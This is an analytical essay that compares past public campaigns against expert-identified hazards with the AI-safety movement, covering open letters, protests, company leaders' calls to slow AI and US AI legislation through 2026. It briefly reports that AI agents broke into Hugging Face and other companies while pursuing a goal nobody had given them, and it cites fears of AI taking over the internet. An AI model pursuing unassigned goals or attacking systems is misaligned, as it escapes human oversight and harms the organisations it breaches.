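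Most experts thought genetically modified (GM) food was safe. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 research projects and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. In a European survey the same year, 61% of respondents opposed encouraging GM food and 23% were in favour.

Shoppers lost little by refusing GM food, because the early GM crops saved farmers work or money but offered little to people eating them, and supermarkets could buy ordinary soy instead. Monsanto, the leading producer, could lobby governments but couldn't make supermarkets stock an ingredient their customers didn't want. Europe did not insist on replacing GM crops where doing so would have cost more. European farmers still feed animals large amounts of imported GM soy, and the resulting meat needs no label.

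### What separates success from failure

The table applies the six conditions used for the earlier campaigns and adds industry opposition and the availability of a substitute.

| Condition | DDT | Ozone | Climate | Recombinant DNA | GM crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Yes, dead birds | From 1985, in images of the hole | Slow, now growing | No | No |
| Personal stake | Some | Skin cancer | Remote for many | Laboratory staff and neighbours | Yes, food |
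| Simple demand | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Existing organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Professional ones | Yes |
| Unity among the experts | Grew slowly | Partial until the late 1980s | Very high | Partial | Against the campaign |
| Political opening | Courts and a new agency | In the 1970s and from 1986 | Brief and partial | Yes, through research funding | Yes, member states could block approvals |
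| Industry opposition | Strong | Strong until 1986 | Very strong | Little | Strong, but supermarkets gave way |
| Substitute | Yes | Yes for sprays, later for other uses | Partial, and late | Other or safer experiments | Yes, ordinary crops |
| Result | US ban | Treaty and phase-out | Partial measures | Pause, then rules | Lasting restrictions |

Expert agreement doesn't distinguish the successful warnings from the unsuccessful ones, since it was strongest on climate and weakest behind the opponents of GM crops. Visible harm doesn't either, because biologists and European shoppers both acted against dangers that nobody had seen. Established organisations took part in every case, including the least successful one. Strong industry opposition delayed action on DDT and CFCs but did not prevent it.

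All four of the more successful campaigns had a substitute and a simple demand, while climate campaigners had neither in 1988. These cases can't show which matters more, because the two tend to go together. "Use a different propellant" is a simple request only if there is another propellant. The substitute may matter more, judging by the nuclear campaigns. The freeze was a simple demand but offered nothing to replace new weapons, and it failed, whereas the test ban succeeded and let governments continue testing underground.

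A political opening was also present in all four, but, as Goodwin and Jasper objected, almost anything can count as one.

A substitute may not exist when a warning first appears. According to Pielke, DuPont identified the leading replacement for one of its main CFCs in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, but the replacement had no market without regulation. Solar power was far too expensive to replace coal in 1988 and is now often cheaper. Yoshua Bengio's attempt to build AI with no goals of its own could likewise matter politically as well as technically, because companies would have less reason to resist limits on the systems he fears if this AI could do most of the profitable work.

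### The warnings that nobody remembers

These five cases are famous, which can distort the comparison. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, 50 about products with a substitute and 50 about products without one, and ten in each group succeed. Having a substitute makes no difference. Historians write about all 20 successes. They also write about 30 of the failures without a substitute, because companies with nothing else to sell fought for decades, but about none of the failures with one. Among the cases they record, warnings succeed every time when there is a substitute and only a quarter of the time when there isn't.

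| | Remembered successes | Remembered failures | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a substitute | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Without a substitute | 10 | 30 | 25% |

A researcher who studied only the remembered cases would conclude that substitutes were decisive, though the true success rate was 20% in both groups. A fair test would start from a list of warnings made before anyone knew the outcome, such as every hazard a national academy reported on in a given decade. The table of five cases is not based on such a test.

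Experts have also warned about antibiotic resistance. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, cautioned in his Nobel lecture in December 1945 that taking too little of it could breed resistant microbes. Specialists have repeated the warning since then, and few dispute the basic danger. A study in *The Lancet* estimated that resistance directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Governments have restricted some uses of antibiotics, especially on farms, but no mass movement has formed. When someone dies of a resistant infection, relatives usually hear that the cause was an infection, and patients generally want the drugs.

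Other warnings reach a large audience but turn out to be wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The book sold about two million copies, and an organisation he co-founded, Zero Population Growth, gained tens of thousands of members. He described a frightening harm and made a simple demand, that people have fewer children. Famines killed many people in that decade, but far fewer than he predicted, as farmers raised their yields and the world's death rate fell.

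## Dissent among AI researchers and the campaigns built on it

Dissent has spread quickly among the people who build AI, but campaigns seeking a mass membership are still small. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help prepare a way to slow down the industry. The largest street protests about the dangers of AI have drawn a few hundred people.

### Six open letters, 2015 to 2026

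| Letter | Demand | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Research priorities, January 2015 | Study how to make AI safe and beneficial | More than 150 at first, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 30,000, including Yoshua Bengio and Musk |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Hundreds, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
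| Right to warn, June 2024 | Let employees warn about risks without punishment | 13 current and former employees, 11 of them from OpenAI |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public wants it | More than 100,000 in the end, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Help develop the means to slow AI down | 1,134 employees of AI companies at launch |

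The Future of Life Institute wrote the 2015 letter mainly for researchers. The letter described benefits as well as dangers, so even people who thought the press exaggerated the dangers could sign. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants.

No company paused AI development in response to the pause letter. Six months after its publication, the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected them to, because executives were in a "race to the bottom". By then, Musk had announced his own AI company.

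The researcher David Krueger suggested keeping the next statement to a single sentence so that more people could agree with it. The heads of the three leading companies had not signed the pause letter, but they signed this statement, which did not commit them to any action. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government was looking at it carefully. He hosted the first international summit on AI safety that November.

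The 13 signatories of 2024 had more to lose, and all four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice that May, after Vox reported it. The signatories wanted every AI company to give up such agreements, let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and protect employees who went public after those channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

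The superintelligence statement appealed to a much wider range of people. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that in a poll released with the statement, about two in three American adults opposed creating superintelligence until it is proven safe and controllable. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the signatories hadn't explained how a ban would work. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that agreeing on a goal motivates people to work out the details. No official could have granted the demand as written, because there was no agreed test for whether a system is superintelligent.

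Pacing the Frontier was narrower. Its signatories asked Washington to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors. It had 1,134 signatories when The Next Web published *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them.

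The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi still took the letter as proof that many employees expect AI research to accelerate soon and are terrified of what might follow.

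The number of signatories rose from 13 to more than a thousand in two years, but dissent grew less sharply. Employees who signed in 2026 were often agreeing with their employers and asking for something milder than the employees who signed in 2024, who were criticising theirs.

### A resignation and an essay

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

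According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, publicly agreed with him but did not resign. Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence do what people intend.

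Four days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He argued that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown how a group of AI systems could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet.

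Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do, and report on whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei wants to give companies time to make each model safe, not to stop training models.

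Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He argues that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good reply to people who wanted a pause for research, but a weaker one to those who wanted time to set up evaluators and international agreements, which Amodei now says the world needs.

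Other company heads mostly agreed with Dario Amodei. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators too, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent evaluation but didn't want a handful of companies to control AI.

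President Trump rejected the warnings. In WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he blames "negative forces" for raising dangers he says won't materialise. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about what he called a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium because of China, and wanted companies to take the lead on safety, though Amodei and Altman had just said they needed the government's help to coordinate.

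Support for federal action came from both left and right, with The Straits Times naming Senator Bernie Sanders, a progressive, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump. After Coxon's resignation, Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Bannon's support matters because Republicans who follow politics closely hear Trump dismiss the warning and Bannon repeat it, so they have no single party line.

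### Why the people giving the warning keep building

The heads of the leading AI companies warn about systems they are still racing to improve. Rachel Carson, by contrast, did not make the pesticides she warned about, and the biologists who called for a pause in 1974 stopped their own experiments.

Their usual explanation is a prisoner's dilemma, a comparison Axios used in the title of *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose Company A and a competitor each decide whether to slow down or race. The invented scores show how good each outcome is for Company A, and the competitor's scores follow the same pattern.

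| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows down** | 3 | 1 |
| **Company A races** | 4 | 2 |

Company A scores one point more by racing, whatever Company B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 points each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down.

The only demand of Stop the AI Race, a protest group in San Francisco, addresses this problem. The group wants the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if all the others credibly do the same. If only A makes the promise, both companies keep racing and A still gets 2. If both make it, each gets 3, so neither can lose by promising. But this works only if each company can check that the other has paused, which Amodei's evaluators are meant to make possible.

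David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and stop pretending they needed permission. Agreements between competitors may break antitrust law, and Amodei wants the government to remove that obstacle. Altman replied that companies could start work on safety without waiting for an exemption. Companies can also act alone for a while, as OpenAI did when it paused training of its newest model for about two weeks that summer.

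According to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon thinks Anthropic's leaders understand the danger but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. Staying in the race could reduce the risk if they are right that a careful company's withdrawal would only leave AI development to careless ones, but it increases the risk if the company's presence makes everyone else go faster. Each company that joins for this reason also adds a competitor, which gives others the same reason to join.

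### The charge of self-interest

Critics say AI companies' warnings of catastrophe advertise their products. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said shortly before Amodei's essay that AI companies emphasised security problems because they planned to sell security products. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a share sale and Musk's company had raised $20 billion to speed up its own work.

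Other critics suspect the companies of wanting rules that keep competitors out. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller AI company, called the proposed coordination "a cartel by any other name". Sacks suggested another motive, that AI companies fear being liable if their products enable a damaging cyberattack.

The charge that the warnings are marketing is the weaker of the two main ones. Coxon says executives express stronger fears in private than in public. He could be wrong about what they believe, but he no longer had a product to promote. The worry is also older than the companies, and Bengio, who runs a nonprofit, shares it. Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, which would be an expensive step to take for publicity. The prospect of a slowdown also pushed stock prices down, according to CityNews' *Trump dismisses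 new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

The charge about competitors is harder to dismiss. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Limits that apply to every company would tend to preserve the leader's position. Karpf therefore objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, similarly said that a few companies couldn't solve AI safety in private, and asked to join Anthropic's evaluation programme.

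Some of the accusers also have commercial interests. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, and Gomez competes with the companies he accuses. Nor does a selfish motive make a warning false. DuPont stood to profit from limits on CFCs, but CFCs were still destroying the ozone layer. Suspicion of Amodei's motives is a better reason to have someone else write the rules than to have no rules at all.

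### Who is trying to build a movement

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. It wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until someone can show that they are safe. A year later, its supporters protested in 13 countries on the same day (Gordon, 2024, *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*).

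Turnout has grown from a very low level. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British branch's own account, says that fewer than 50 people attended the branch's largest protest before 2025. On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched past AI companies' London offices, according to PauseAI (2026). About half came with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harms AI already does. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* quotes Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI Global, telling the crowd that they disagreed about much but had all concluded that AI should slow down.

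Nearly 200 people joined a Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in March 2026. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) puts attendance at the group's July march at about 400, but Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gives a lower figure in its title. A later march in London, after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's posts, drew "hundreds", according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

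PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months, and imagines a march of a million people. From 300 people, that would take 11.7 doublings:

300 × 2^11.7 ≈ 1,000,000

At seven months each, those doublings would take almost seven years, until late 2032. Some of the marchers expect superintelligence within a year or two. The group's own scenario for a mass movement includes a serious but survivable AI disaster that suddenly brings in millions of people.

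PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, and in spring 2026 it had no funding beyond the end of June. Its opponents have far more money. The political fund Leading the Future began with about $100 million, and Fortune (2025) reported that its aims included countering the warnings of Hinton and Bengio.

ControlAI has a much longer list of supporters but asks less of them. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that its mailing list has more than 200,000 people, about a quarter in Britain and the rest in the United States. ControlAI says more than 30,000 people in the two countries used its website in 2025 to send over 160,000 messages to legislators, or about five each. Signing up for emails is not membership, but the list lets ControlAI reach people who might never join a march.

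### Persuading officials or filling the streets

ControlAI's figures allow a rough comparison between private briefings and public pressure. By its own count, about half of the British legislators it briefs in person go on to support its campaign, and more than 110 had done so by the end of 2025. British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which by one estimate won over five to ten legislators, or at least 1,000 emails for each supporter.

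Face-to-face briefings work better than constituents' emails for getting legislators to sign a statement. But legislators who agree to a briefing are probably more sympathetic than the rest, and signing a statement carries little risk for a politician. Emails might matter more later, when a legislator has to vote against a company that promises jobs.

In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour propose to inform both officials and the public. They estimate that about $50 million a year would give ControlAI a concrete chance of achieving an international ban on superintelligence. The title of ControlAI's *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* puts that chance at 10%, but no comparable campaign exists from which to calculate that figure. A commenter in the discussion objects that the plan treats political disagreement as a mistake that information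 can correct. Another briefing wouldn't change the position of a senator who already understands the risk but wants to beat China or keep a donor.

Earlier campaigns give some support to both private persuasion and seeking public help. Soviet scientists persuaded their leaders privately. American scientists tried that in 1945 and failed, but did better with public help a year later. Trump's reply to Amodei suggests that in September 2026 even the head of a leading AI company couldn't count on those in power to listen.

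PauseAI UK organises protests, but it also got 63 politicians to sign a letter in August 2025 criticising Google DeepMind for not giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to a new model. DeepMind gave the institute early access to its next major model, possibly in part because of the letter.

Protest can backfire if people find the protesters extreme, but it can also make moderate campaigners look more reasonable. Brent Simpson and colleagues found the second effect in experiments published in 2022, in which people read about fictional animal-rights and climate groups. No similar experiment shows whether a march for a pause in AI development helps or hurts a researcher asking Congress for safety tests.

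### The six conditions in late 2026

| Condition | Met for AI catastrophe? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Partly | AI agents had broken into real companies, but no one was hurt |
| Personal stake | Hardly | Most people's everyday worries were about jobs and bills |
| Simple demand | Partly | "Pause AI" is short, but no single government can grant a global pause |
| Existing organisations | Partly | The head of a large teachers' union had joined, but most unions had other priorities |
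| Unity among the experts | No | Several company heads agreed on slowing down, but researchers still disagreed about the danger |
| Political opening | Partly | Legislators in both countries were listening, but the US president was hostile |

The judgement about unity is the most open to dispute. Agreement was much greater in September 2026 than in 2023, when most company heads ignored the pause letter. But the agreement was about a remedy, and a politician who wants to wait can still cite Yann LeCun or one of the many researchers who put the risk at 1% or less. However, the test ban succeeded without such unity.

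Like AI safety, the nuclear freeze had wide support in polls, a feared catastrophe that hadn't happened and an unsympathetic president. But the freeze campaign had far more organisations behind it and a single demand. Different AI campaigners want a ban on superintelligence, a global pause, a conditional promise or outside evaluators. Outside evaluators are the easiest of these for one government to require by law, but few people have marched for them.

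Campaigners can choose a common demand and recruit organisations without waiting for an accident. The campaigns against CFCs and DDT suggest that a substitute for the most dangerous systems would also help. Stop the AI Race wants researchers to move from larger general-purpose models to narrower AI tools and safety work. Under its proposal, users would keep existing systems, but AI companies would have to give up the product on which they have staked hundreds of billions of dollars.

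## Whether public support has changed AI law

Most Americans want safety rules for AI, according to polls, but California and New York weakened their bills on catastrophic AI risk before passing them. Public opinion had a more visible effect in 2025, when the Senate refused to stop states from making AI laws.

### How far law follows majority opinion

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known study of this question in 2014. They took 1,779 questions about proposed policy changes that national pollsters asked between 1981 and 2002. For each proposed change, they estimated support among Americans in the middle of the income scale and among those richer than 90% of the population, and recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed it. Then they checked whether the change happened within four years.

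The table shows how strongly each group's support was associated with policy change, first on its own and then after accounting for the other two groups. Bashir (2015) reprints the figures.

| Whose preferences | Weight on its own | Weight with all three included |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Policy seems to follow the preferences of average citizens until the analysis also accounts for those of affluent people and interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens mostly get what they want when affluent people want it too.

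The two income groups usually agree, which makes their influence hard to separate. If they agree on 90 of 100 proposals, only the other ten can show whom politicians follow. Bashir simulated data in which average citizens had a true weight of about 0.4, and found that Gilens and Page's method estimated it as near zero in more than 20% of trials. Gilens replied in 2016 that Bashir had kept only about one in 20 of his simulated data sets, the ones most like the real data. Without that selection, and without another step that shrank the weights, fewer than 1% gave a result near zero. Gilens's argument is stronger, because a result can be common among selected data sets and still be very rare overall.

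Bashir's simple count is harder to dismiss. The two income groups took opposite sides on 185 proposals, and average citizens got their way on 47% of them. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien similarly found in *When do the rich win* that the rich won 53% of disagreements. But these counts may overstate average citizens' influence, because average citizens opposed change more often than the affluent did when the two disagreed. Only 588 of the 1,779 proposals became policy, so people who opposed a change usually won without influencing anyone.

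Other critics doubt that income is the main divide. *The Party or the Purse* (Lax, Phillips and Zelizer, 2019), a study of 49 Senate votes, found that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent and paid too little attention to party. Peter Enns, another critic, agrees in the blog exchange *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”* (2026) that the "affluent" in these data are roughly the top fifth of earners. They are not the billionaires who finance campaigns over AI, so the finding about interest groups probably matters more here.

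Popular proposals also often failed in these data. Changes that at least 80% of middle-income Americans wanted happened within four years 47% of the time, compared with 52% for changes that at least 80% of affluent Americans wanted. The defeat of one popular AI bill would therefore not be unusual.

### The rival polls on California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to write a safety plan for any AI model that cost more than $100 million to train. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe, or was about to, if the developer had ignored its plan or fallen short of the industry's best practices. The legislature passed the bill by a large majority in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

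Both sides promoted polls. Garrison Lovely compared several of them in The American Prospect just before the final votes.

| Who paid for or promoted the poll | Date in 2024 | Who answered | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill | May | Californians | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation | July, early August, late August | Californians | 59%, 65%, 70% |
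| California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters in California | 28% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters in California | 62% |
| Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor | September | Registered voters nationwide | 80% |

The Chamber's 28% came from a question that gave only arguments against the bill. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) includes the wording. Respondents read that the bill would create an agency to decide how companies could develop AI, that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that companies might leave the state. Few small startups could have spent the $100 million that would have brought them under the bill. Just before this question, respondents had read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California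 within five years. The state then had about 18 million jobs in total. Among respondents, 46% opposed the bill.

AIPI's questions included arguments from both sides but described the bill more attractively. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described developers as liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". 20% of respondents objected, even though liability on those terms is hard to oppose.

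The September poll deserves the most weight, because Ball helped write it. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it after reading a short argument from each side. When the same people compared longer arguments, 54% sided with supporters and 28% with opponents. When they saw which politicians, companies and scientists were on each side, the figures were 48% and 33%. Most Californians would probably have backed the bill after hearing a fair description of it, but a well-funded campaign against it could have cut the margin considerably.

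Polls also produced opposite results on who should regulate AI. Rosenblatt found that 51% preferred federal policies and 25% preferred state policies. In AIPI's joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government. Congress had done very little, so AIPI's question was closer to the choice Newsom faced.

Newsom also heard from people with more at stake than the average voter. Lovely reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator hired lobbyists with ties to him. Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did eight Democratic members of Congress from California and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. A director of the industry group Chamber of Progress called such laws "science fiction fantasies" in the group's *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*. Elon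 Musk and a large service workers' union supported the bill, and Anthropic said that the benefits of an amended version probably outweighed its costs.

The veto fits Gilens and Page's finding about interest groups, but it doesn't show that lobbying caused it. Companies had also lobbied the legislature, which passed the bill anyway. Newsom's stated reason was that rules based on a model's size and cost would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He also risked little with voters, since even AIPI acknowledged that they cared less about AI than about other issues.

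### Congress refuses to block state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Technology companies wanted to avoid fifty sets of rules, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort to keep the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

This time the outcome matched majority opinion. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 59% of voters opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws, and Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. Common Sense Media campaigns for children's safety online, and one poll question included its own argument. When asked whether Congress should leave state laws alone because a ban could weaken protections for children, 70% agreed.

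Republican governors, state attorneys general of both parties, child-safety groups and musicians also fought the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter ban with Cruz but abandoned the deal because it didn't protect children and artists well enough. Catastrophic risk played a small part in the argument. The final count also makes the opposition look larger than it was, since Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once he knew he had lost.

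That December, President Trump tried another route: an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding money from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Politicians in both parties objected. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the administration would leave child-safety laws alone, but the administration made no such promise about laws on catastrophic risk. This suggests the White House thought attacking child-safety laws would be more unpopular than attacking catastrophic-risk laws.

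### The safety laws that passed

Newsom signed a narrower California law, SB 53, in September 2025. State senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047, drafted it with advice from an expert panel that Newsom had set up after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and bars them from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic danger. Anthropic endorsed the bill, which left out SB 1047's liability for catastrophes.

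A majority had probably supported SB 1047 too, so public opinion can't explain why only SB 53 became law. The bill had changed, and so had some companies' attitudes to it. Polls may have encouraged Wiener to try again, but they weren't enough to get the stronger bill, SB 1047, enacted.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote it, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The changes removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect in January 2027.

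Illinois legislators passed a safety bill for the most advanced models in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Soon afterwards, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft federal law that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that, in return, large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or an AI system acting without meaningful human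 oversight.

Campaigners used polls to put pressure on Obernolte in his district. In May, Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reported that majorities there opposed what it called his efforts to weaken California's protections. In July, he and Trahan nevertheless introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have replaced state rules on catastrophic risk with a national standard.

### The White House accord

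On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

Two weeks earlier, Trump had rejected guardrails altogether. The midterm elections were five weeks away, so public opinion may have influenced him. The executives may have too, since several of them had just asked for outside evaluators. The accord also fell short of the mandatory independent standards that most Americans wanted, according to a Quinnipiac poll.

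Several of the measures that people count as "AI regulation" have little to do with catastrophe.

| Measure | Main subject | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Catastrophic risk | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Catastrophic risk | Law |
| RAISE Act, New York | Catastrophic risk | Law from January 2027 |
| Illinois safety bill | Safety of the most advanced models | Passed by legislators in 2026 |
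| FRONTIER Act, Congress | Catastrophic risk | Under revision |
| White House accord | Companies' own safety controls | Signed, but voluntary |
| Connecticut's AI bill | AI in employment, consumer protection, children | Passed by legislators in May 2026 |
| House bills on online harms, including chatbots | Children | More than a dozen cleared a subcommittee in December 2025 |
| Local bans and moratoriums | Data centers | Many in force |

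### What officials believe

Most local US officials agreed with the public that government should regulate AI, though disagreement may be one reason legislators ignore public opinion. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

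Republican and Democratic officials expected similar harms from AI but differed more over what to do about them. Most expected AI to increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%), and 72% supported rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Such rules could cover biased hiring software as well as catastrophe, so the 72% figure doesn't measure how many officials were worried about losing control of AI.

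More than half of the officials surveyed (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30% felt ready. Such officials may depend heavily on whoever offers to explain the subject, whether a safety group or a company's lobbyist. The survey is more than three years old and left out the state and federal legislators who write most AI laws.

Politicians can also misjudge what voters want. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron reported in 2018 that American politicians, especially Republicans, considerably overestimated how conservative their constituents were. If legislators similarly misjudge public support for AI regulation, publishing polls could change their votes even if public opinion stays the same.

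### Since the November elections

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and some already claim a mandate to act on AI. Miller and colleagues quote Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who wants to protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". A law protecting any one of these could satisfy him without reducing catastrophic risk.

Trahan has started to rewrite the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would override only weaker state laws and would require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. This is the clearest case so far of an election changing a bill on catastrophic risk, though the bill may have changed because Democrats won, regardless of what their voters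 thought about AI.

Members of both parties have also founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. More than two dozen have joined, and they plan to help write bills and brief Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a separate House panel on AI because it would take power from their committees.

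A strict federal law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. If all members vote, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and at least 56 Senate seats, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and up to 11 in the Senate.

The Cato Institute therefore expects more action from the states, where legislators introduced over 1,000 AI bills in the past two sessions. It objects that one large state's safety law can in effect bind companies everywhere, because they develop each model for the whole country. Supporters of such laws welcome this effect, because a majority in the California or New York legislature could in effect set national rules that Congress has not passed.
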